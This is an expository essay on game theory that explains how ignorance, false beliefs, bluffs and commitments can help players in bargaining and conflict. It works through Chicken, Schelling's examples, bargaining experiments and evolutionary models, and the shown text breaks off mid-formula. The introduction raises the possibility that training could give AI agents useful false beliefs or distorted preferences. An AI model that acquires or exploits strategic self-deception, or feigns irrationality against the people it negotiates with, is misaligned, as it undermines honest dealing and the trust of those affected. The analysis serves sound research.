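# When Ignorance and False Beliefs Help in Bargaining and Conflict, and Whether AI Agents Would Acquire Them

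## Why knowing more can hurt a player but not a lone decision-maker

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. One of its older, more surprising findings is that a player can benefit from ignorance, and perhaps even from error. Economists and nuclear strategists worked out much of the basic idea in the 1950s and 1960s while thinking about wage talks, house sales and superpower crises. Later researchers asked whether evolution or learning could give players useful false beliefs. The same question now arises for AI agents, programs that act and negotiate on someone's behalf, because developers train and select them based on results. If a false belief improves an agent's results, training might produce that belief.

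It is close to a truism that free, true information never lowers what someone choosing alone can expect to get. All this may seem to conflict with that principle but is consistent with it, as a little arithmetic shows.

### Choosing alone

Suppose a collector can buy a painting or pass. Buying gains her 10 if the painting is genuine and loses her 6 if it is fake, while passing leaves her with 0. She thinks the painting is equally likely to be genuine or fake, so buying is worth half of 10 minus half of 6, which is 2, and she buys.

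Now an expert offers to examine the painting for nothing. If he is never wrong, she will buy after a good verdict and pass after a bad one, and before hearing the verdict she can expect half of 10, or 5. Suppose instead that he is right three times in four. After a good verdict the purchase is worth 6 to her, after a bad one it is worth −2 and she passes, so she expects 3. Suppose, finally, that he is hopeless and gets it right 55 times in 100. Even a bad verdict then leaves the purchase worth 1.2. She buys whatever he tells her and expects 2, exactly what she had before he turned up. She cannot fall below that. In symbols, with *a* for an option, *e* for the evidence and *u* for the payoff:

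E[ max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*) | *e*) ] ≥ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*)]

On the left she picks the best option after seeing the evidence, whatever it turns out to be, while on the right she picks one option in advance and sticks to it. She can still pick that option after seeing the evidence, so the left side cannot be smaller. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's explanation that the person is "free to ignore the observation".

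Philosophers usually credit the result to Savage or to I. J. Good, who published his version in 1967. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) traces it to Janina Hosiasson, who proved it in 1931, and notes that it also appears in Frank Ramsey's unpublished papers.

The result concerns expected payoffs, and true information can still mislead in a particular case. There is a one-in-eight chance that the painting is genuine and the expert, who is right three times in four, condemns it. She then misses a gain of 10 that she would have had without him. The result also assumes a chooser who updates her probabilities correctly, keeps the same preferences and takes the option with the highest expected payoff. Wheeler argues that even a lone chooser may have reason to refuse free information if she has no exact probabilities to begin with. His example is someone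 who would pay at most 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 if Germany wins the World Cup, but would not sell it for less than 90. Such a person has a range of probabilities, and an observation can make the range wider. This limit on the principle doesn't involve other people, and the harm that other people bring arises even when everyone's probabilities are exact.

The collector's case also assumes that calling in the expert does not change whether the painting is genuine.

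### When someone else responds

Other players are not like paintings. They may act differently once they find out that she has taken advice.

Wheeler shows this with a small game from the game theorist Martin Osborne. Call the players Ann and Bob. Ann can play safe, which earns her 1 whatever happens, or she can trust Bob, which earns her 2 if he makes the plain choice and 0 if he gambles. Bob has two gambles to choose from. One is right and the other wrong, and a coin toss that neither of them has seen decides which. With the one adjustable number in Osborne's game set at a half, Bob's payoffs are these:

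| Bob's choice | If Ann trusts him | If Ann plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 2 | 1 |
| Right gamble | 3 | 1.5 |
| Wrong gamble | 0 | 0 |

When Bob has not seen the coin, a gamble gives him 1.5 on average if Ann trusts him and 0.75 if she does not. The plain choice is better either way. Ann can work this out, so she trusts him, and each of them gets 2.

If Bob sees the coin and Ann knows he has seen it, the right gamble now beats the plain choice in both columns. Ann can work that out, so she plays safe, and Bob ends up with 1.5 and Ann with 1. Both get less than they did when Bob couldn't see the coin, even though the information was free. If somebody offers Bob a look in front of Ann, he should refuse.

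Bob can ignore what he saw, as Savage's chooser could, and he would gladly promise to. But if Ann believed the promise and trusted him, he would get 2 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. Ann knows this, so he has no way to convince her that he will ignore the coin.

Wheeler does not dwell on a third case, in which Bob peeks and Ann never suspects. She trusts him, he takes the right gamble, and he gets 3, his best result. So Bob's knowledge hurts him only if Ann is aware of it. Neyman makes this point more generally in *The Positive Value of Information* (1991). He argues that the familiar examples of harmful information compare the equilibria of two different games, one in which everybody knows the player is uninformed and one in which everybody knows the player is informed. He puts both situations inside a single larger game and shows that improving one player's information, while leaving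 everyone else's unchanged, cannot make that player worse off at equilibrium.

Used cars are the standard example from real markets. In George Akerlof's 1970 account, which Wheeler retells, a dealer loses sales because buyers know he can tell good cars from bad ones and fear paying a good car's price for a bad car. Warranties are the usual solution, but Wheeler points out that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also work in principle.

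Information can help or hurt players in a game. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples in which it helps every player, helps only the one who receives it, helps only the one who does not, or hurts both. Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, are the only class that avoids these surprises, and only under certain conditions. Information can also do harm without any loss of trust. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) studies games in which players have private and imperfect information about some fact that affects their payoffs. The better-informed player can earn less than the poorly informed one, because he may know more about the fact but be less sure what his rival will do. These games have only one equilibrium, so the result does not depend on choosing an unfavorable one among several.

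### The game of Chicken

The game of Chicken is a cruder example, but it is the most useful one for bargaining and conflict. Two drivers, Ann and Bob, head straight at each other, and each must either swerve or keep going. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. The table lists Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
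|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *best reply* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Bob swerves, Ann's best reply is to go straight, which gives her 4 rather than 3. If Bob goes straight, her best reply is to swerve, which gives her 1 rather than 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes. In one, Ann goes straight and Bob swerves, and in the other, Bob goes straight and Ann swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could then gain by going straight.

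In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. Suppose Bob goes straight with probability *p*. Swerving then earns Ann 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, and going straight earns her 4(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half. Ann then has no reason to prefer either action, so she can randomise too, and if she also goes straight half the time, Bob is in the same position. Each driver expects 2, and they crash one time in four. This is the only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy, and both do worse than if they had both swerved, which would have earned them 3 each.

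Now suppose each driver can normally watch the other and turn the wheel at the last moment, but somebody has painted over Ann's windscreen, and Bob knows it. Ann has to choose her course in advance, and Bob will see it and choose his best reply. If she swerves, he will go straight and she will get 1. If she goes straight, he will swerve and she will get 4, so she goes straight. Economists call a player in her position a *Stackelberg leader*, meaning someone who commits to an action first and profits from the other player's best reply.

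Bob, who sees everything, gets 1. If his windscreen were painted over as well, he would be back in the original game, where he could expect 2 in the randomising equilibrium, so being able to see leaves him one point worse off. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) treats this as a basic example of harmful information: where moving first is an advantage, the second mover loses by seeing the first move. Bob could announce that he will go straight no matter what he sees, but Ann has no reason to believe him, because once he sees her car coming straight at him, he gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing. The Bob who had seen the coin faced the same problem.

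Ann's advantage depends on Bob's knowing about the paint. If he doesn't, he may hold his course and wait for her to turn, and then they crash. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) made the same reservation when he first discussed such tactics, in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He wrote that ignorance of the other side's commitments may be an advantage "if the ignorance is fully appreciated". This condition concerns *observability*, which is how likely the other player is to learn a player's true beliefs or preferences before acting. Bob needs to learn a simpler fact, the state of a windscreen, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose he learns of the paint in time with probability *q*, and gives way only if he does. Going straight then earns Ann 4*q*, and swerving earns her 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so she does better by going straight only if *q* is more than one half.

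### Four drivers who go straight

Bob, in the other car, can see only that Ann is not turning. There are at least four possible explanations, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them.

She may lack information, going straight because she cannot see Bob's car and has nothing to react to. She may hold a *distorted belief*, one that differs systematically from the truth and that she really acts on. For example, she goes straight because she is wrongly sure that drivers like Bob always give way. She may be *bluffing*, which means signalling a belief she does not hold while acting on accurate private ones. In that case she looks reckless but can still steer, and she goes straight only as long as she thinks Bob might turn. Or she may be under a *commitment*, having visibly given up the option of acting differently later. If she has thrown the steering wheel out of the window, she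 goes straight whatever she believes about Bob.

It is easy to confuse a bluff with a commitment. A New Statesman article that discusses Chicken mentions feigned drunkenness and the discarded wheel together, as ways in which it could be rational to appear irrational. Feigning drunkenness is a bluff, while discarding the wheel is a commitment. If Bob refuses to turn, the bluffing driver swerves at the last moment and gets 1, but the driver without a wheel crashes. The driver who cannot see also crashes, as does the driver with the false belief unless she notices her mistake in time.

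They also differ in how much they can harm Ann elsewhere. A missing steering wheel binds her on one road. If she is convinced that other drivers always give way, she believes it on every road, including those where nobody knows what she believes and nobody gives way because of it. A bluff doesn't carry that risk, but it fails if Bob can read her mind.

Real cases are not always easy to classify. Schelling describes a house buyer who feels firmly resolved not to raise his offer because he is convinced the seller will give in, and the seller does. The buyer himself may not know whether he was bluffing, because he may not know what he would have done if the seller had refused. Schelling also saw why real obstinacy might work better than pretended obstinacy, since a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a man who truly is. But his main subject was commitment, which binds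 a person by limiting his options, even if he sees the situation clearly.

In *On Escalation* (extracts reprinted by the Hudson Institute), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described bargaining tactics by which a player can rationally profit from "irrational conduct or from the expectation of irrational conduct". If the expectation is enough, an agent can hold accurate beliefs and get what it wants through a bluff or a binding contract. If the agent must actually behave irrationally, and only a real error reliably produces that behaviour, competition will favour agents that are mistaken. Kahn's phrase leaves open whether competition among agents, including AI agents, rewards distorted beliefs themselves or only their outward effects.

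## How being uninformed can win a bargain

Suppose a buyer values a house at 20,000 dollars and its owner would sell for anything above 15,000. Both men would prefer any price in between to no sale. Economists call the set of divisions that both sides prefer to a breakdown the *bargaining range*. Even if each man knows the other's limit, that doesn't settle the price, because whichever price in the range one man insists on, the other knows he would give way rather than lose the sale. In his 1956 essay, Schelling looked to tactics to explain how the price gets settled, and his central claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, the buyer might make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than 16,000, forfeiting 5,000 if he does. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so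 once the seller has seen the bet, he can either take 16,000 or keep the house.

Ignorance can help a bargainer when both sides can bind themselves to an offer and each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer final. Face to face, whoever says them first wins. Bargaining by post is riskier, because a letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other man learns of it only when it arrives. The buyer might sign for 16,000 on the same day the seller signs for 19,000, which would make a sale impossible. Now suppose the buyer is on a ship from which he can send letters but not receive them, and the seller knows this. A letter from the seller can no longer stop the buyer from signing, but the buyer's letter can still stop the seller. The seller realises that the sale will go through only if he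 holds back, so he does, and the buyer gets his price.

As with Ann's painted windscreen, ignorance helps only if the other side knows about it. Schelling (1960) wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that genuine ignorance can help a player "if it is recognized and taken into account by an opponent". The seller must therefore also still be free to act on what he knows. If he signed his own letter yesterday, hearing about the ship today helps neither man.

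### A threat that does not arrive

Being out of reach can also protect someone from a threat. Schelling remarks that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he can't find at home. This works in some cases and goes badly wrong in others, as an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose the racketeer demands 100 from a shopkeeper and threatens to smash her shop if she doesn't pay. Smashing it would cost her 500, and it would cost him 20 in trouble and risk. Once she has refused, he would rather not carry out the threat, so he commits himself beforehand by boasting to his associates that he will.

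If the extortionist's threat reaches the shopkeeper, she pays, since losing 100 is better than losing 500. If he knows she has left town without leaving an address, he makes no threat, because it couldn't bring him any money and would only commit him to a pointless attack. She then keeps both her 100 and her shop.

Now suppose she has left town and he thinks she is at home. He makes his boast, sends his message, hears nothing and smashes the shop. She loses 500 and he loses 20. She is as ignorant as before, but this time she would have lost much less by getting the message and paying.

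He may also be unsure whether the message will reach her. If he thinks it will with probability *r*, he expects 100*r* − 20(1 − *r*) from threatening her, which is positive whenever *r* is more than one sixth. She is safe only if he is at least five-sixths sure that he can't reach her, so a vague reputation for being hard to find wouldn't be enough to protect her. The less he would lose by carrying out the threat, the surer he has to be for her to be safe.

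Schelling points out that being out of town, or refusing to believe a threat, is no use once the person making it has committed himself. A player also can't safely leave a delivered letter unopened, because the sender will have assumed that he would read it and acted on that assumption. Being unable to receive messages has another drawback in games where the two sides also need to cooperate, because the player misses useful proposals as well as threats.

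Schelling used the same reasoning to explain why outside troops may be better than local police at controlling a riot. A mob can intimidate policemen who live among its members, but it has trouble communicating threats to strangers. He mentions the Detroit race riot of 1943, which state troops put down after the local police had failed. The example doesn't test his explanation, because state troops differ from local police in many other ways. He also saw that the soldiers' ignorance would help only if the rioters noticed it. Otherwise a rioter might make a threat, get no response and feel obliged to carry it out. He therefore advised soldiers to avoid eye contact and act as if they could not tell one rioter from another.

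In his more awkward example, a motorist who sees a policeman's signal and ignores it is insubordinate, and the policeman has to give him a ticket. If the motorist instead avoids looking at the policeman and takes a right of way he doesn't deserve, he may seem merely stupid, and the policeman has little reason to leave his post and chase him. The motorist chose not to see the signal, but he gets away with it because his ignorance looks accidental.

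### Seeming irrational and being irrational

Deterrence often rests on threats that would hurt the side carrying them out. In Schelling's examples, a government threatens massive retaliation over a small encroachment, or a driver threatens to ram a car that won't yield. Neither would want to go through with it, and the other side knows that. In his 1956 essay, Schelling considers several ways around the problem. A player can bind himself through contracts or delegates. He can also pretend to be vengeful, although Schelling suspected that this works best for people who really are. Or he can pretend to believe, mistakenly, that carrying out the threat would cost him very little. This last option is a bluff, which requires only that others think he is mistaken.

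As with obstinacy, though, being genuinely irrational or uninformed may work better than pretending to be. If a man knocks at the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets ten dollars, he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Similarly, a person facing a threat can pretend to be too dim to understand it or too stubborn to care, but genuine ignorance or disbelief may be best of all. Schelling adds that if this fails to convince the other side, and they commit themselves to the threat, both sides lose. Someone who is only pretending can still back down, like the bluffing driver in Chicken.

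By 1960 Schelling had turned this into a general point about rationality, writing that "it may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational." He thought of rationality as a collection of separate abilities, some of which lie outside the person, such as a working hearing aid, a reliable postal service or sensible partners. Someone who fears extortion could drug himself, but he could equally well move somewhere remote, get a court to freeze his assets or break the hand he signs cheques with. Only the drug affects his mind, and none of these measures requires a false belief. Much of what looks like useful irrationality in Schelling's work is the lack of some ability.

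His evidence that people exploit real irrationality is thin. He had heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes seem to cultivate a carelessness about injury that makes them hard to threaten and good at threatening others, but he admitted that he knew this only at second hand. Being immune to threats can also be a disadvantage. Some threats only describe what a country would really do if attacked, and both sides gain when such a threat deters an attack. An opponent who can't understand threats, or won't believe them, won't be deterred by these either.

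### Refusing to see the other side's demand

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested strategic ignorance in a simple bargain. Two players, A and B, divide 100 points. Each names a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A makes the first demand. If B will see it before making his own, A can act as a Stackelberg leader and ask for 99, since B's best reply is to ask for 1. But if B chooses not to see the demand, and A knows this, A can't pressure B by asking for a lot, because B will ask for the same amount whatever A does. B still moves second, but strategically it is as if they moved at the same time. Many divisions are now equilibria, and Poulsen and Roos assume that people settle on the obvious one of 50 each. In theory, B therefore raises his share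 from 1 to 50 by refusing to look. To become the leader himself, he would also have to show A a demand that he could no longer change.

The experiment took place in Copenhagen in 2006 with 254 participants, who kept the same role for 15 rounds and were randomly paired in each round. In the main version, which had 72 participants, B decided whether to see A's demand, and A learned of B's decision before making the demand. At first, fewer than 40% of the B players refused to look, but by the end more than 85% refused.

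In a second version, with 44 participants, A did not find out what B had decided, so refusing to look could not influence A. Most B players chose to look from the start, and only about 10% still refused in the later rounds. B players took much longer to learn that information could hurt them. They seem to have learned this largely from experience, since those who had earned more by refusing were more likely to refuse again.

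Refusing to look was worth far more when A knew about it:

| | B refuses to look | B looks |
|---|---|---|
| A knows what B decided | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| A does not know | 21.4 | 33.7 |

These are B's average earnings in points. Refusing earned B more than twice as much when A knew about the refusal, which is Schelling's condition. When A knew, A asked for exactly 50 in 343 of 382 cases. When A did not know, A asked for about 60 on average, B asked blindly for about half, and they often ended up with nothing.

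The advantage was still much smaller than the theory predicts. In a version where B always saw the demand, A asked for only 60 on average, not 99, and B earned 34.6. Greedy demands were risky because many B players responded by deliberately asking for too much, which ruined the deal. About 70% of them did so when A demanded 80. Refusing to look prevented these quarrels without lowering A's earnings. In the main version, A earned 46.1 when B refused and 45.9 when B looked, so B's gain came from points that the two would otherwise have destroyed, and A had little reason to resent the refusal.

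### Not looking as a reason for trust

People may even welcome deliberate ignorance in others. Someone who agrees to help before asking how much trouble it will be seems more dependable than someone who asks first. The *envelope game* gives a reason for this. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) analyses a version played only once.

Suppose a sealed envelope contains the size of Ann's temptation to cheat Bob, which is small 60% of the time and large otherwise. Ann decides whether to open the envelope, and Bob sees whether she does. Bob then either walks away, leaving both with 0, or deals with her. If he deals, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 3, or cheat, which gives her 1 when the temptation is small and 5 when it is large. Bob loses 9 if she cheats when the temptation is large.

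If Ann opens the envelope, she will cooperate when the temptation is small and cheat when it is large. Bob can then expect 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9, or −1.8, so he walks away and Ann gets nothing. If she leaves it sealed, she can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.6, from cheating and 3 from cooperating, so she will cooperate. Bob can work that out, so he stays and they each get 3. Ann doesn't have to promise anything, because she lacks the information that could make cheating worthwhile.

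It works only within limits. Write *p* for the probability of a small temptation, *a* and *b* for what Ann and Bob get from cooperation, *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ for what Ann gets by cheating when the temptation is small or large, and *d*ₕ for Bob's payoff when she gives in to a large one. Hilbe and colleagues show that Ann will cooperate without looking when

(*c*ₕ − *a*) / (*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ) ≤ *p* < −*d*ₕ / (*b* − *d*ₕ)

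With the numbers above, *p* must be at least one half and less than three quarters. If large temptations are more common than that, Ann cheats even without looking, so Bob leaves. If they are rarer, Bob deals with her even if she looks, so she opens the envelope and sometimes cheats him.

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) introduced the original game, which has many rounds, and Bob can end the relationship after any of them. Suppose Ann earns 1 each time she cooperates and there is always a four-in-five chance of another round, so that an honest relationship is worth 5 to her. Cheating would bring her 2 in three rounds out of four and 10 in the fourth, or 4 on average. If Bob will leave as soon as she looks at what cheating would bring, she stays honest, because 5 is more than the average of 4. If he lets her look, she will cheat when she finds a 10. In general,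 the relationship has to be worth more than the largest gain from cheating if Ann looks, but only more than the average gain if she doesn't.

Neither model requires people to work out this reasoning. Both papers simulate populations in which successful strategies spread, and cooperation without looking can emerge from that process. In the repeated game, however, a population in which Ann always cheats and Bob always leaves is also an equilibrium, whatever the payoffs. Cooperation without looking requires Bob to be able to tell whether Ann has looked. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people can often tell whether someone is deliberating, because deliberating slows the person's reactions and may make them blush or stammer.

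The evidence from studies of people is less secure than the mathematics. Researchers at Yale and Harvard reported in 2016 that people trusted helpers more if they hadn't checked the cost of helping, and that people were less likely to check when others were watching. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure.

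### When the ignorance is deliberate

Ann's sealed envelope protects Bob, but ignorance may be less welcome when it gives a player an excuse to take more. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) studied this with 592 participants in Cologne, who each played once.

A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder could accept the chosen offer or reject it, which left both players with nothing. The first offer always gave the proposer 6 euros and the second always gave her 4. A random draw determined what each offer gave the responder. Half the time, the first offer gave him 5 and the second gave him 1, so both players preferred the first. The other half of the time, these amounts were swapped, and only then did the proposer have to choose between a selfish offer and a fair one. The responder always knew which situation they were in.

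In two versions, the rules determined what the proposer knew. When proposers knew that their interests conflicted with the responder's, 9 of 16 made the selfish offer. When the rules kept them uninformed, 15 of 16 made it without knowing that it was selfish. Asked about each possible offer, 15 of 16 responders would accept the selfish one from an ignorant proposer and 11 of 16 would accept it from an informed one, though with so few people this difference is only suggestive (p = 0.077 on a one-sided test). There is stronger evidence of a difference in earnings, with ignorant proposers averaging 5.69 euros over both situations and informed ones 5.19. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2025), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, report a similar pattern in experiments built around the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or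 refuse it.

In the other three versions, the proposer could find out the responder's payoffs for free. The table shows how many responders would accept the selfish offer and the proposer's resulting average payoff. Responders always accepted the fair offer, which gave the proposer 4.

| What the proposer knew, and why | Responders accepting the selfish offer | Average value to the proposer |
|---|---|---|
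| The rules informed her | 11 of 16 | €4.13 |
| The rules kept her ignorant | 15 of 16 | €5.63 |
| She chose to look | 14 of 35 | €2.40 |
| She chose not to look | 7 of 12 | €3.50 |
| She tried to look and succeeded | 8 of 20 | €2.40 |
| She did not know, and the responder could not tell why | 21 of 31 | €4.06 |
| The responder could not tell whether she knew | 8 of 16 | €3.00 |

Conrads and Irlenbusch had expected responders to treat deliberate ignorance as harshly as deliberate selfishness. Responders accepted the selfish offer from 58% of proposers who had chosen not to look and 40% of those who had looked, though chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.326). The 35 responders who faced an informed proposer gave better evidence that ignorance is treated more leniently. Fourteen of them accepted the selfish offer, but 21 said they would have accepted it if the proposer had not looked.

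Even so, choosing ignorance was far less effective than having it imposed. At these acceptance rates, a proposer who had openly declined to look could expect 3.50 from the selfish offer, less than the 4 she could have had by looking and making a fair offer. The 3.50 is a rough figure because that group had only 12 responders, but it doesn't support the idea that proposers gain by openly choosing ignorance.

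Ignorant proposers did better when responders were unsure of their motives. In one version of the experiment, an attempt to look failed half the time, so a responder who met an ignorant proposer could not tell whether the proposer had tried. Deliberate ignorance could therefore pass for bad luck, as Schelling's motorist hoped it would. Of the 63 ignorant proposers, 25 had chosen not to look and 38 had tried and failed. Acceptance rose to 68%, and ignorant proposers earned 5.20 on average, against 4.83 for those who had found out. The published version, *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2013), concludes that strategic ignorance pays when opponents are uncertain about intentions. On the acceptance rates alone, the benefit is slight, since the selfish offer was worth 4.06 and the fair one 4.

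At least some proposers seem to have had this in mind. When responders could see whether the proposer had looked, 23 of 95 proposers chose not to look, compared with only 4 of 32 when responders could not see. One proposer explained that not looking gave him an excuse for the selfish offer. Twelve of the 23 said they would have made that offer even if they had known what it meant for the responder, while only 3 of the 35 who looked and found a conflict made it. People who avoided the information were probably less generous to begin with, so responders had some reason to be suspicious.

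The effect also depends on what the player doesn't know. In the Cologne experiment, the proposer always knew what she would get. Conrads and Irlenbusch contrast this with 1982 work by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, in which informed negotiators offered less to opponents when they knew those opponents didn't know how much money there was to divide.

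## The case that selection favours distorted preferences and beliefs

Proposers in the Cologne experiment did better when responders couldn't tell whether the proposers' ignorance was deliberate. A trait that someone inherited or unknowingly picked up has the same advantage, because nobody can accuse him of choosing it. Competition alone may therefore produce players who sincerely hold distorted preferences or false beliefs that help them.

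Economists long assumed that competition selects against distorted preferences and beliefs, which is sound reasoning if the distortions don't change what anyone else does. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that firms which fail to maximise profits lose out to firms that do, even if no owner understands her own costs. On this view, a shopkeeper who overestimates demand orders too much stock, earns less than her rivals and eventually closes. But if her rivals respond to her mistake, she might gain more from their response than she loses on the extra stock.

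### Two sets of payoffs

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study this that economists call the *indirect evolutionary approach*. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) contrasts it with the usual, direct approach, in which evolution determines each player's action. In the indirect approach, evolution determines each player's preferences, and the player chooses an action based on them.

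The method has two steps. First, each player does what seems best given her own preferences and beliefs, however distorted, and she and her opponent reach an equilibrium on that basis. The modeller then checks what each player actually earned, in money, food or offspring, and makes the types that earned more become more common in the next round. A feeling such as guilt can affect what a player chooses, but it isn't counted as part of her earnings.

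*From Teleology to Evolution*, by Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, illustrates this with a game of trust, shown here with added numbers. If Ann refuses to trust Bob, she keeps 5 and he gets nothing. If she trusts him, he can reward her, which gives her 10 and him 6, or exploit her, which gives her nothing and him 10. Some people in Bob's role have a conscience, which makes exploiting Ann feel worth only 5, so they reward her.

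If Ann can see whether Bob has a conscience, she trusts him only if he does. Bob's actual payoff is then 6 with a conscience and nothing without one, so conscience spreads, even though it stops him from taking an extra 4 every time someone trusts him.

Huck and Oechssler apply the method to vengeance. A proposer divides two units, either equally or by keeping nearly everything, and a vengeful responder enjoys refusing an unfair offer even though he loses the small share he was offered. If proposers can recognise him, as Güth and Yaari assumed, they offer him half, so he never has to take revenge and earns far more than a responder who would accept anything. Huck and Oechssler doubt that people can usually recognise each other's types, but they prove that vengeance can spread in small groups even without such recognition. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative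 Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, likewise found that players inclined to return harm for harm can be more successful.

### Why a small distortion pays

Many early papers each examined one trait in one kind of game. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, gave a general reason why, in almost every game, some distortion should benefit the player who has it.

An undistorted player already chooses the best action for herself, given what her opponent does. Payoffs are almost flat near that action, so a slight distortion that moves her a little way from it barely lowers her payoff. But her opponent may respond to the move, and because he doesn't choose his action to suit her, even a small change in it can make a real difference to her payoff.

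In symbols, let *τ* be the size of her distortion, with zero meaning none. Her real payoff Π depends on her action *x* and his action *y*, and both actions may shift with *τ*:

dΠ/d*τ* = (∂Π/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*τ*) + (∂Π/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*τ*)

The first term is the *direct effect*, which comes from her own change of action. When *τ* is zero, this effect is zero, because she is already maximising Π and so ∂Π/∂*x* is zero. The second term, the *indirect effect*, comes from his response and need not be zero. If it isn't, a small distortion of the same sign raises her payoff.

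The proof needs several assumptions. Actions must vary continuously, as prices and quantities do, and the equilibrium must leave each player room to do slightly more or slightly less. Payoffs and distortions must be smooth enough to differentiate three times, and the equilibrium must shift smoothly as the distortion grows. Players must know each other's preferences, or at least end up playing as if they did. Types with higher average earnings must grow faster than those with lower earnings, whether through children, imitation or a larger share of the business.

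Heifetz and colleagues show that, under these conditions, a population can't settle into a state where everybody maximises real payoffs. "Almost every game" here means every game except those in which the indirect effect is exactly zero, and in those a small random change to the payoffs would almost certainly make it nonzero. The theorem doesn't identify which distortion selection will favour or imply that any distortion will do, since a little spite usually hurts in games where a little altruism helps.

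It also leaves out some important games. In Chicken, Ann can only swerve or go straight. If she overrates the payoff from a crash by half a point, she still prefers to swerve when Bob goes straight, so the two equilibria in which neither driver randomises don't change. If she overrates it by more than one point, she will go straight whatever Bob does, and if he knows this, he will swerve. Only a large error helps her, so the argument about hilltops doesn't apply.

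Infinitely repeated games, and many games with private information, tend to have so many equilibria that the theory can't predict which one a small distortion would lead to. This is a serious limitation because real negotiators often meet repeatedly and keep secrets.

Selection can still favour distortion when there are only two actions. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (2021) models groups whose members learn by repeatedly choosing between a helpful action and a more selfish one. If they learn from their true payoffs, some settle on the helpful action and others on the selfish one, and those who settle on the selfish one earn more. Selection therefore favours members who overvalue the selfish action's rewards, because they are more likely to settle on it.

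### A worked example with two firms

Suppose Ann and Bob each own a firm, and both firms make the same product at no cost. The price is 12 minus the total quantity they produce. If Ann expects Bob to produce *y*, her most profitable quantity is half of 12 − *y*, and Bob reasons the same way. When both know the true demand, they produce 4 each, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose Ann is convinced that the price is 15 minus the total quantity. Bob knows the truth and what Ann believes. Her best reply is now half of 15 − *y*, while his is still half the difference between 12 and her quantity. In equilibrium, she produces 6 and he produces 3. The price falls to 3, and she earns 18 while he earns 9. If Ann knew the truth and could commit to her output before Bob chose his, she would also produce 6, so her false belief gives her the output and profit of a Stackelberg leader.

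If Bob had kept producing 4, Ann's extra output would have lowered the price to 2 and cut her profit from 16 to 12. He produces 3 instead, so the price is 3 and she earns 18 on her 6 units. If he didn't know about her error and she expected him to produce 4, she would produce 5.5 and earn only 13.75.

A smaller error is an even better bargain. If Ann believes that the intercept, the 12 in the price formula, is 12.3, she produces 4.2 and Bob produces 3.9. Her own change of output costs her 0.04, and his response earns her 0.42. For an error of size *τ*, the direct effect on her profit is −4*τ*²/9 and the indirect effect is 4*τ*/3 + 2*τ*²/9, so her profit is

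16 + 4*τ*/3 − 2*τ*²/9

The direct cost grows with the square of the error, so a small error costs her little. Her profit peaks at an error of 3, and an error above 6 leaves her worse off than if she had known the truth.

Bob could be wrong in the same way. If his error is *t*, the most profitable error for Ann is 3 − *t*/4, and the same formula gives Bob's best error in response to hers. Each error is the best response to the other when both of them overestimate the intercept by 2.4. They then produce 4.8 each, the price is 2.4, and each earns 11.52.

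The next table compares this error with having none. Ann's profit comes first and Bob's second.

| | Bob is accurate | Bob overestimates by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is accurate | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| Ann overestimates by 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player has an option that is better for them whatever the other does, but both do worse if both take it than if neither does. The error raises Ann's profit from 16 to 17.92 if Bob is accurate, and from 10.24 to 11.52 if he is mistaken too. The same is true for Bob, so they both end up with the error, and each earns 4.48 less than if both knew the truth. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

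Neither of them has to choose the error for this to happen. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, study a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play games of this kind. They find that if the population starts with a full range of errors, everyone eventually overestimates the intercept by

*b*²*α* / (4 + 2*b* − *b*²)

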